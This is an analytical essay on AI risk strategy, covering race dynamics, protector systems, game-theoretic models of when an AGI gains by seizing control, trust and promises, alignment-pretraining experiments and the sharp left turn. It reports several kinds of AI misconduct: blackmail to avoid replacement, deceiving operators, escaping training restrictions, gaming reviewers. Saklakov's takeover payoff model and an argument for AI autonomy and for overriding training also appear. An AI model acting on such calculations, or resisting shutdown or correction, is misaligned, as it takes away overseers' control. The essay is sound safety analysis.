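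Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers it unclear who is currently ahead and puts any lead at a few months. He describes how a leading developer could "burn" its lead by pausing for extra precautions until a competitor catches up. But the developer can't also use those months to get into a position to stop the competitor. If a developer with a three-month lead spends two months on safety tests, its advantage in the four-month example falls from 1.7 times to 1.2 times, while a careless developer would keep its whole lead.

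A coalition could ease this problem. If the three leading developers work together and the fourth is a year behind, the three can spend several months on safety and still be ahead. But Bostrom warns that an agreement to pause creates a prisoner's dilemma, because each party may gain by continuing in secret. He suggests that inspectors could check whether the largest AI data centres are idle, though this would work less well for small or hidden ones.

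The lead may also shrink. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive but thinks cheap ones will probably follow. A coalition that can easily watch five huge data centres might then have to watch thousands of smaller ones.

### Stopping every attempt

A protector may have to stop many serious attempts to cause an existential catastrophe with AI, and a single failure may be enough to allow one. If there are 20 attempts and the protector has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that it stops them all is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If its chance of stopping each one is 99.9%, the chance that it stops them all is 98%. The table shows the chances for more attempts.

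| Hostile attempts | Stops each with 99% reliability | Stops each with 99.9% reliability | Stops each with 99.99% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 2,000 | Almost 0 | 14% | 82% |

If the number of attempts rises tenfold, the protector must fail a tenth as often to keep the overall risk about the same. Good general defences lower the reliability needed. If vaccines, shelters and backup systems would keep nine out of ten successful attacks from becoming existential catastrophes, a protector that is 99% reliable does as well as the 99.9% reliable one in the table.

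These figures hold only if attempts succeed or fail independently. A 5% chance of a flaw that any attacker could exploit would limit the chance of staying safe to 95%. Attackers may also learn from earlier failures. But a protector that reliably catches attackers will discourage others from trying.

The number of attempts depends partly on how fast dangerous capabilities spread. Open-weight models are especially important here, because anyone can download and modify them, and the developer can't take them back. Suppose that good defences take two years to build after the first superintelligence appears. Suppose also that attackers make 20 serious attempts a year once an open-weight model is equally capable, and that temporary defences stop each attempt with 99% reliability. The result depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the first system:

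| Lag of open-weight models | Attempts before good defences are ready | Chance of stopping them all |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0 | 100% |
| 18 months | 10 | 90% |
| 6 months | 30 | 74% |
| 3 months | 35 | 70% |

A developer's safety training may do little to lengthen the lag. Nielsen cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found that retraining an open model to help far more with obtaining pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. A coalition could instead forbid the release of the most capable models, but this would make it harder for outsiders to find their faults. Partly for that reason, Nielsen reluctantly favours open release.

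### When everyone has an obedient system

If several rivals build cooperative systems of their own, it might seem that nobody needs a protector. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. His argument has four steps:

1. The first AGI systems will follow their owners' orders, because the people in charge like power and because obedience seems easier to build than good values.
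2. If progress is fairly slow, no owner will find it easy to stop everyone else from building AGI. An owner who tried would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, which could fail or lead to nuclear war.
3. More and more people will therefore control AGI systems that can improve themselves.
4. Eventually one of them will order a system to hide, grow stronger and attack, and whoever does this first will probably win.

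Herd compares the situation to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players. The attacker's system could prepare in automated factories, underground or even far from Earth, so the others might have no chance to respond. He also expects the worst owners to attack first, because better people are more reluctant to risk mass destruction. This could lead to extinction or a permanent dictatorship, even if every system did what its owner wanted.

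The danger grows with the number of owners of superintelligent systems. If each owner has a one-in-1,000 chance of ordering an attack in any year, then with nine owners, the number of states with nuclear weapons, the chance of peace is about 91% for ten years and 64% for 50 years. With 100 owners, these chances fall to 37% and less than 1%. Herd thinks people could survive for a while if a few governments controlled all the systems, but not indefinitely unless the systems found better ways to coordinate.

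A commenter on the post argued that two of Herd's claims conflict. If the first attacker wins, its attack must also stop others from building new systems, and a well-meaning owner could have used the same abilities to stop them earlier. If nobody can stop new systems from appearing, an attacker can't win for long either. Herd replied that stopping everyone else might be possible but very bloody, so a decent owner might put it off and a ruthless one might do it instead.

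This reply supports Herd's pessimism but changes his conclusion. The danger would come largely from decent owners being reluctant or slow to act, and they might act sooner if they understood this. Herd revised the post two days later, and now thought the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop others before the technology spread, even if doing so was risky.

The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma may also be too pessimistic, because an owner may prefer peace if others keep it. Suppose that lasting peace is worth 90 to a government, victory 100 and defeat nothing. If a first strike has an 80% chance of success, striking is worth 80. A government that trusts its rivals to hold back will hold back too, but one that expects to lose to a surprise attack will strike first. In that case, inspections and reliable promises could keep the peace. If a first strike has a 95% chance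 of success, striking is worth 95, so the government does better to strike even if it trusts its rivals.

Superhuman advice could help in the first of these cases. Each owner's system could point out that a war would leave its owner worse off, and perhaps suggest an agreement the owner had not thought of. Some readers also doubted that attackers would have such a large advantage in fields other than biotechnology. But an honest adviser might tell a ruthless owner to attack if the chance of victory were 95%.

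Herd eventually placed his hopes in a coalition. He thought the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI might understand the danger clearly enough to declare a worldwide halt to further development. They would use their system to enforce the halt with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely to give other governments a reason to accept it. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he later hoped that the US government would recognise AGI's importance to national security early enough to work with China on slowing the spread of AGI.

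### Danger without rogue systems

Nielsen thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer, whether people or machines used that power, and that people focus too much on whether it would escape human control. Superintelligence could greatly speed up science, and he fears that science may contain a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most people. This idea is a stricter version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which also covers expensive technologies.

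Nobody knows of such a recipe, but one possible candidate is mirror bacteria. Scientists would build these from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them, and researchers who had worked towards creating them have publicly abandoned the work.

A few people have wanted to end the world. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse and attacked people with chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens and affected thousands, but fell far short of its aims. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they usually lack.

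An aligned system could refuse harmful requests, but Nielsen expects armies, open-source groups and people who want unrestricted access to knowledge to build systems that refuse much less. He also thinks unrestricted systems are easier to build, because people have to agree on what a system should refuse, whereas a system designed only to understand the world has a clear goal.

He also argues that alignment work may bring the danger closer. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT much more polite, which helped make it very popular. That popularity drew huge amounts of money and talent into the race to build superintelligence. AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for alignment work because aligned systems sell better, but nobody has the same reason to pay for preventing the spread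 of dangerous technologies.

The ChatGPT example makes it plausible that alignment work speeds up AI, but the size of the effect is unclear, since some other method or product might have started the race soon afterwards. The harm from this speedup also doesn't always outweigh the benefits of alignment work. Suppose alignment work cuts the chance of a rogue superintelligence from 30% to 10%, but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 10% to 20% by giving people less time to prepare. The chance of avoiding both rises from 63% to 72%. If the chance of misuse instead rises to 40%, the chance of avoiding both falls to 54%. A good protector would keep the risk of misuse low, so Nielsen's argument is strongest if no such protector is possible.

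Byrnes objects that if one superintelligence comes to dominate the world, its alignment matters most. Nielsen agrees that alignment would then be necessary, but replies that companies are likely to supply enough of it anyway. If no single organisation becomes dominant, he expects many parties to build superintelligence and come into conflict, and he doesn't think present institutions could handle this.

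Nielsen would rather people worked on institutions and defences outside the AI companies. Fire shows the promise and the difficulty of general defence. One person can start a deadly fire for free, yet societies live with the danger because they have building codes, alarms and fire brigades. He cites estimates that fire cost the United States $55 billion in losses in 2014, and that the country spent another $273 billion on protection. These defences took a very long time to develop, and most fires stay in one place, unlike an engineered pandemic.

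General defence would also have to work in every field that contained a recipe for ruin. If there were ten such fields and a 95% chance of adequate defence in each, the chance of adequate defence in all ten would be only 60%. Nielsen admits he doesn't see a complete route to safety. Even work on defences will increasingly need advanced AI, and paying for that AI will strengthen the companies he wants to counterbalance.

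### Whom the protector serves

A first system strong enough to stop every dangerous project could also stop every political opponent. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that a superintelligence's creators or funders might give it the goal of serving only them. Bostrom argues that all humans should get a significant share of the benefits. He thinks that if the benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share could give someone a very long and very good life, so ensuring that everyone gets something matters more than the exact division.

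However, a guaranteed share of wealth would not give people any control, and permanent rule by a small group could itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose later systems carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe without a protector and 2% with one. If there is a 10% chance that the protector's owners use it to impose permanent tyranny, the total risk falls to about 12%. If that chance is 25%, the total risk rises to about 27%. With these numbers, the protector lowers the total risk only if the chance of tyranny is below about 18%.

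Dividing control among several parties would make tyranny less likely. If five governments must all approve any use of the system, and each independently has a 20% chance of wanting to abuse it, the chance that all five want to is about one in 3,000. But any one government could then block a necessary defence. If only four must approve, the chance that enough of them want to abuse the system rises to about one in 150, but no single government can block its use. Nielsen suggests learning from the US Department of Defense, which has immense power but has never carried out a coup.

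Another difficulty is whether the protector would have the right to stop projects in countries that had not agreed to it. A commenter on Herd's post argued that an aligned superintelligence must at least block unaligned ones, but that doing so could bring it into conflict with people who objected. If it had a conscience, it might refuse to fight them and let dangerous projects continue, but people would no longer regard it as good if it did fight. An advance agreement on what the protector may do would make this conflict less likely, but it would not bind governments that refused to sign.

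The protector's powers could be fairly narrow. It might only stop people from building dangerous systems, and only for a fixed period, rather than govern the world. Finding hidden projects could still require it to watch laboratories and computers everywhere, and whoever received that information would gain power over everyone else. Herd mentions Omohundro's suggestion that encryption could allow such surveillance without a general loss of privacy, but doesn't know whether this is possible.

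It is also hard to decide whether people should be able to switch the protector off. An off switch would let them correct mistakes, but an attacker might be able to use it too. A protector that nobody can switch off would, as a superintelligence, tend to guard its goal. That is somewhat reassuring, but only if its designers got the goal right.

### When to build it

Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe, but leaves people without the protection of an aligned system for longer. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese compares the two effects. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he finds that natural disasters, nuclear war and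 climate change add far less risk each year than alignment research removes, so on those grounds alone it is better to wait.

Risks from other new technologies weaken the case for waiting. McAleese uses Ord's estimates to put the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.08 percentage points a year, much less than McAleese's estimate of the gain from a year's research. But the estimated gain is very uncertain, and the risk might be concentrated in the few years after a dangerous technology appears.

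In a 2026 paper, Bostrom reaches a very different result because he looks at how long people now alive can expect to live. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it immediately had a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, their life expectancy would be (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 for any *x* below about 97%.

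In this calculation, protection against other global dangers accounts for very little of the fall in the death rate. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, so adding 0.08 percentage points for other existential risks hardly changes the 97% threshold. The result therefore depends almost entirely on medicine, and would be nearly the same if the superintelligence cured ageing but protected nobody from hostile AI.

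How long people should wait also depends heavily on their goal. Suppose that superintelligence now has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Under Bostrom's basic model, which maximises the life expectancy of people now alive, the best choice is to launch immediately. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should wait about 24 years if other existential risks are 0.08% a year and a successful superintelligence would remove them all. If it would remove only half of them, the best wait is about 31 years, because launching sooner would give less protection. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations, for whom humanity's survival matters most, to later work.

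In his more detailed models, the best choice is often a short pause, of months or a few years, after AGI exists but before its full release. He expects safety to improve fastest then, partly because researchers could study the actual system. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he adds that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

The same period might be unusually dangerous, because systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or destabilise governments. In one version of the model, the general death rate doubles when AGI becomes available. This shortens the best pauses only modestly, but a greater danger would shorten them more. Limited defensive uses of the new system, such as finding software flaws or designing vaccines, could provide some protection during the pause, but only if researchers could keep the system under control.

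## How early outcomes change expectations and incentives

Early success could lower later risk even if it produced neither better alignment methods nor a system able to stop rivals. People who have lived safely with AI may be less inclined to shut down the next system at the first doubt, and a system that expects people to leave it alone has less reason to attack them first.

### A trust game

Suppose humans and a powerful AI each choose whether to cooperate or strike first. The payoffs are as follows, with the humans' first in each cell:

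| | AI cooperates | AI strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Humans strike** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither side gains by attacking a partner that cooperates, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because cooperating with an attacker yields nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

If *p* is the chance that the other side will cooperate, cooperating is worth 4*p* and striking is worth 2 + *p*, so cooperating is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. When *p* is 0.6, cooperating is worth 2.4 and striking 2.6, but when *p* is 0.7, cooperating is worth 2.8 and striking 2.7. A track record that raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore changes the best choice, even though neither side's aims have changed.

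A modest record of good behavior can raise the estimated probability that an AI partner is cooperative from 0.6 to about 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the estimate rises this much if a cooperative partner would certainly have behaved well so far and a hostile one would have had a 36% chance of giving itself away. If a hostile partner would have behaved just as well, the estimate should stay at 0.6.

Cooperation lasts only if each side's confidence that the other will cooperate reaches the threshold. If humans are 90% sure that the AI will cooperate but the AI is only 50% sure that humans will, the AI strikes, and humans who realise this will strike too. How people treat early systems therefore matters as well as how those systems behave.

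One side could also break the deadlock by moving first. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) recounts Totschnig's 2025 argument that humans and an AGI able to destroy each other would be in an assurance game, and that humanity's best option might be to surrender. With the payoffs above, an AI that has nothing left to fear gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by attacking, so it cooperates and humans get 4. If the AI has different payoffs and prefers to attack, humans get 0. Mutual attack would give humans 2, so surrendering is better for them if they think the AI is more than 50% likely to respond by cooperating.

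Mossakowski and Grass find this far too pessimistic. They object that Totschnig's model gives each side a single turn and leaves out the many chances people will have to show an AI that they are willing to cooperate. By surrendering, humans would also give up any leverage they still had.

### When fighting pays whatever humans do

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates when an AGI would do better to seize control. The AGI earns 1 point in each period it operates. While humans stay in control, they have a chance *s* of shutting it down for good in each period. If the AGI takes over, it loses a fixed number of points and the first period's earnings, but it no longer risks being shut down.

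If *q* is the weight the AI gives to the next period relative to the present one, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − *q*(1 − *s*)) and taking over is worth *q*/(1 − *q*) minus the cost. With a *q* of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 50 points and taking over 99 minus the cost. The AI therefore fights if a takeover costs less than about 49 points. Saklakov's formula gives these results for other levels of risk:

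| Chance of shutdown in each period | Value of cooperating | A takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90 |
| 1% | 50 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 |
| None | 100 | It never pays |

Human trust can lower the AI's incentive to fight. People who have had good experiences with AI may try to shut it down less often, which makes cooperation worth more to the AI. Saklakov holds this incentive fixed when he analyzes how the two sides respond to each other, but he notes that an AI expecting an imminent attack would have more reason to fight.

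His main theorem concerns an AI that loses nothing by taking over from humans who trust it. He argues that no stable peace is possible with such an AI, because humans who understand its incentive will try to shut it down first. For example, raising the AI's payoff for striking trusting humans from 3 to 5 in the trust game makes striking its better choice whether humans cooperate (5 instead of 4) or attack (2 instead of 0). No record of good human conduct can then change the AI's choice, and humans who know this will strike too.

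If the AI would lose by fighting, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because humans may still attack if they wrongly suspect that it is hostile. Saklakov therefore concludes that an AI must be aligned and that humans must be able to see that it is. Early success with cooperative AI could reassure people about a system that did not want to fight them.

The theorem's proof is informal, and its conclusion is too strong in the borderline case, where the AI would do equally well by attacking or keeping the peace. Such an AI gains nothing by switching to attack, so peace is still an equilibrium in the usual sense, though a fragile one. The model also assumes that every takeover succeeds. If an attempt had only a 50% chance of success, and failure meant shutdown, the AI in the 1% example would expect about 49.5 points from a takeover with no other losses, slightly less than from cooperating.

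Saklakov also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but argues later in the paper that working out an advanced AI's incentives may be computationally intractable. If so, people will have to judge the AI by its record, and they may judge it wrongly.

### Promises and growing autonomy

A human record of keeping promises would matter most to an AI that is deciding whether to reveal something about itself. Suppose developers offer a system a reward for admitting that its goals differ from theirs. The reward is worth 10 to the system, an admission followed by a broken promise is worth 0, and silence is worth 4. The system does better by admitting the difference if it estimates the chance that the developers will keep their word at more than 40%. If they had kept such promises to earlier systems, its estimate might well be that high.

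However, keeping small promises is weak evidence that a developer will keep large ones. If breaking a promise would lose a developer $10 million worth of future cooperation, it has good reason to keep a promise that costs $1 million but might break one that costs $50 million.

Current commitments leave developers with most of the control. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Mossakowski and Grass note that it allows Claude some independence, but say that humans still set the ultimate goals and make the final decisions. They want developers to negotiate such constitutions with their systems, include the systems' preferences in training, and discuss updates with them instead of announcing a shutdown.

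Mossakowski and Grass argue for what they call autonomy-supporting parenting. People give the AI strong guidance at first, then gradually let it make more decisions, starting in limited areas, as it shows that it is cooperative. The aim is for the AI to develop its own values instead of merely complying. They argue that control would have to succeed forever, whereas a gradual transfer lets early failures happen while systems are still weak. They also expect that an AI would eventually rebel if people treated it only as a tool.

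Mossakowski and Grass concede that giving up control carries "considerable risks". The values an AI develops for itself may not be compatible with human values, and few developers may adopt the approach. An AGI might also conclude from the wars and environmental destruction in human history that humans are unfit to survive. Mossakowski and Grass think these risks are smaller than those of permanent control, but they do not estimate either.

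Their practical evidence comes from Cade, an AI agent built on Claude that emailed them after reading an earlier version of their paper. At first, Cade's operator approved each action it took outside its own workspace, but over about three months the operator came to let it write and send emails independently. Cade also kept a log of conflicts between its stated positions and its trained tendency to comply. It held to its position once and gave way six times, noticing only later.

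This shows that an operator can expand an agent's freedom step by step, but not that doing so makes the agent safer. There was no comparison with an agent under ordinary control, and much of the evidence is Cade's own account. Mossakowski and Grass also suggest using the log to measure strength of personality, so an agent would score higher by overriding its training more often. A higher score would be desirable only if the agent's own positions were better than the ones its developers had trained into it.

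### What AI systems learn from text about AI

Later systems will learn about earlier ones mainly from text. Language models have already been trained on a great deal of science fiction and safety research in which AI turns against people. Some researchers fear self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model behaves badly because its training text led it to predict that an AI would.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then giving them thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any training as an assistant. The researchers had generated documents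 to match the first set of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the text. The models then received identical training as assistants and were tested with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on the positive stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra negative stories also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour and could more easily learn to avoid it. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving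 well over a long task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same kind of stories on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. OpenAI added the stories in midtraining, a stage between general training on text and later training for particular tasks, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the positive stories still helped a little. In more realistic conversations, positive and negative stories mostly had similar effects, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither made a significant difference on average.

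Anthropic's researchers had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fictional test in which a model can blackmail somebody to avoid being replaced. They think Claude 4 failed such tests because its safety training left gaps, where it relied on what it had learned about AI from fiction. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories of AI behaving admirably, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and improvements from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

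The documents a model is trained on can also affect what it learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if their earlier training documents described different specifications.

But a small share of contrary examples may undo the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about AI dispatchers that assign crews to trading ships according to a charter of fair rules. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The second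 model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as the first.

The documents also had only a weak effect in situations that the later examples didn't cover. They raised compliance only from 19% to 53% for two rules that a model had read about but that no later example demonstrated. These experiments used an invented world and mostly a single run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods. Still, the results suggest that the behavior developers reward affects a model more than the stories they train it on. If a company trained its model on stories about honest AI but occasionally rewarded it for cheating, the model might still cheat, even if it praised honesty.

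A good record from early systems might help most with models that come to see themselves as superhuman. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's worry that the problem may become far worse at that point, because text about superhuman AI is much more negative. Since no superintelligence exists, everything written about how one behaves is theory or fiction. Real examples of very capable systems cooperating would begin to change that. They might also influence a superintelligence more than invented stories, which it could probably recognise as its developers' work. But the training text will also include records of attacks such as the one on Hugging Face.

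### Laws and shared rules

Laws and institutions can change both sides' expectations at once. Salib and Goldstein propose property and contract rights, but simpler rules could also help in the trust game, where both sides already prefer peace.

A law that takes 1 point from whoever strikes would lower the payoffs for striking from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1. This would reduce how likely each side must think the other is to cooperate, from more than two-thirds to more than one-third, before cooperating is its own better choice. Even a side that doubts the other might then cooperate. But the law has this effect only while someone can punish the AI.

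A rule can also help without any penalty if it lets each side know what to expect of the other. Mossakowski and Grass draw on the game theorist Robert Aumann, who showed how players can coordinate by following a shared signal. For example, humans and an AI might agree to cooperate as long as independent inspectors report no preparations for an attack. If each expects the other to follow the inspectors' report, neither gains by ignoring it. People could set up such inspections with early systems and find flaws in the inspections while mistakes could still be corrected.

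### When success lowers people's guard

The same good record could make people careless, as in Bostrom's scenario of falling accident rates. In Saklakov's model, relaxed oversight lowers the risk of shutdown, which gives the AI less reason to fight, but it may also reduce what the AI would lose in a takeover. An AI that faces a 1% risk of shutdown in each period and would lose 60 points in a takeover will cooperate. Suppose trust reduces the risk to 0.1%. The AI still cooperates if the loss falls to 20 points, but attacks if it falls to 5. Early success is therefore safer if people use the off switch less often but keep it in working order.

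Developers may also test less after early success. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw and tests catch 90% of such flaws, leaving a 1% chance of releasing a flawed system. If early success lowers the chance of a flaw to 4%, but the developer cuts back testing until it catches only 50% of flaws, the chance of releasing a flawed system doubles to 2%. If the tests still caught 80%, that chance would fall to 0.8%. Some reduction in testing is reasonable when the danger has shrunk, and becomes complacency only when it goes further than the evidence justifies.

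A good record can weaken rules as well as habits. After years without accidents, legislators may repeal the safety rule that prevented them, or never pass one, because companies can see what the rule costs them but nobody can see the accidents it prevents. Success also encourages customers to give AI more important work, so the next failure does more damage.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a small case of past success misleading a developer. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mainly used for chat, but it did not prepare the new ones to act on their own with software tools. The company found the problem in tests during training, but a more capable system might have hidden it.

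Competition can lead developers to cut safety tests even when they are not complacent. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Miles Brundage warns that rapid AGI development is driving companies to cut corners. Evidence of danger could change the mind of a developer that cuts tests because it thinks the danger is small, but a developer in a race may already know the danger and would need an agreement or a law that also bound its rivals.

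### The pauses and policy changes of 2026

Events at two companies in 2026 offer a rough test of whether AI developers become less cautious when nothing goes wrong. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the safeguards it applies to increasingly capable models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

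Both companies became more cautious that summer, after failures:

- In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new failures in a model that the company had trained for long tasks and was using internally on a limited scale. Its existing tests had not detected them. It suspended access to the model, then used what it had learned to design new tests and improve the model's alignment.
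- In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026).
- The same month, after the cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
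- In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked this to an agent that had escaped restrictions during training.

All five changes fit the idea that developers relax when things go well and become more careful after a scare. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five fitting would be about 3%. But that figure is right only if the changes were independent, and four of them happened at two companies within about ten weeks.

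Other explanations fit the same events. Anthropic's new condition about its lead suggests that it changed its policy because of competition rather than because it thought the danger had passed. The models also became much more capable during the year, and governments and the public were paying closer attention, so the companies might have taken more precautions that summer even without the incidents. Even the cause of a single pause can be hard to establish, since the Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which its agents had probed US government websites.

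Another difference is that Anthropic weakened a written promise about its future conduct, whereas the pauses were actions the companies took. A company can weaken its promises and still act carefully, as Anthropic did when it paused some of its training six months later. But later AI systems may read about the February change, which gives them some reason to doubt promises that depend only on a developer's goodwill.

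None of these cases shows how developers behave after a long period of cooperation from highly capable systems, because no such period has occurred. The months before February were at most a period without a major disaster, and the systems were weaker. A fairer test would compare developers that had recently had a serious incident with developers that had not, where both groups had similar models and equally close rivals. That would be difficult because there are so few leading companies, and they all learn of one another's incidents and may respond to them.

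## What early success proves about later systems

Early success could also matter as evidence. If the first highly capable systems cooperate, people may conclude that later systems are less dangerous than they had feared. How much less they should worry depends on how likely they would have been to see the same early cooperation if later systems were going to turn on them.

Suppose an observer considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, cooperative early systems lead to a cooperative superintelligence. Under the second, cooperation breaks once systems can succeed without humans. If early success has a 90% chance under both hypotheses, seeing it gives the observer no reason to favor either. If it has a 90% chance under the first but only 60% under the second, seeing it raises the probability of the first from 50% to 60%, since (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

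The table gives the result for other assumptions, keeping the chance of early success at 90% if cooperation carries over.

| Chance of early success if cooperation later breaks | Belief in carry-over after success | Belief in carry-over after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

In the second row, a failure changes the observer's belief three times as much as a success does, because success is fairly likely under both hypotheses, while failure is rare under only one.

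Repeated success is stronger evidence than a single success only if the cases are independent. If ten developers succeed independently, the numbers in the second row give a belief of about 98%. But suppose the 60% is the chance that weak systems in general find it worthwhile to cooperate. Then all ten developers succeed or fail together, and ten successes are no stronger evidence than one.

### Why success might not carry over

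A system's behavior shows how it chooses among the options it has had. An AI that has never been able to copy itself to computers its developer can't reach has given no evidence about whether it would. More capable systems will have many such options, and testers may not think of some of them until a system uses them.

Cooperation may also have been merely prudent, lasting only until the system's odds in a fight improve.

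The training methods could fail too, if they depend on people recognising bad work. Suppose a system gains 1 point when a misleading answer passes review and loses 1 point when a reviewer catches it. Where reviewers catch 95% of misleading answers, the system loses an average of 0.9 points for each one, so training discourages them. On subjects where reviewers catch only 40%, it gains an average of 0.2 points, so the same training encourages them.

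Depending on which explanation is right, a system's conduct would change when a new option appeared, when an attack became more likely to succeed, or on subjects that people could no longer check. Researchers can look for each of these changes before a system is strong enough to do much harm.

### The sharp left turn

Some writers think early success would be almost worthless as evidence. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects some AI will eventually perform well far outside its training, and will master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He predicts its alignment will fail at the same time, and calls this the sharp left turn. Such a turn doesn't require an AI that redesigns itself, since humans overtook the other animals without redesigning their brains.

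His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection produced hunger and sexual desire because they led our ancestors to pass on more of their genes. When an ape that can't reason about reproduction acts on these drives, it also tends to spread its genes. Humans came to understand the connection but didn't adopt spreading their genes as their goal. They kept the desires and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

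Soares expects the same split in AI because many different tasks require the same skills, such as accurate thinking and good planning. Training on those tasks therefore pushes a system towards general competence. Nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goals its developers prefer, and a competent system also has reasons to survive, which work against any trained habit of accepting shutdown.

He imagines a company called OpenMind whose early results are excellent. Its systems pursue goals that the operators describe in English. In video games, they let certain characters remove them from the game, and they don't strip-mine in Minecraft. They also answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. The training that kept its beliefs accurate still works, but the training that made it accept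 shutdown no longer does, and the system starts to deceive the operators when that is useful.

In effect, Soares uses the top row of the table. He expects AI to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, giving people a false sense of security. He denies that his view is unfalsifiable, but admits that people who doubt it now may still doubt it when it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might AI that passed certain thresholds of capability without such a turn, although he says only that he hopes to recognise those thresholds when he sees them. AI has become far more capable since he wrote, but because he set no thresholds in advance, it is hard to say how much that should count against his view.

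*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at Goodfire AI, gives a more detailed mechanism. Suppose most of the logarithms in a model's training data happen to begin with 2, and the model learns to expect a 2. When it later uses a wrong logarithm to simulate a suspension bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and a clever model will trace the error and correct it. Suppose instead that training meant to make a model nice also teaches it to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but no failed simulation will show that the desire is a mistake, so whether the model keeps it depends on what it already wants.

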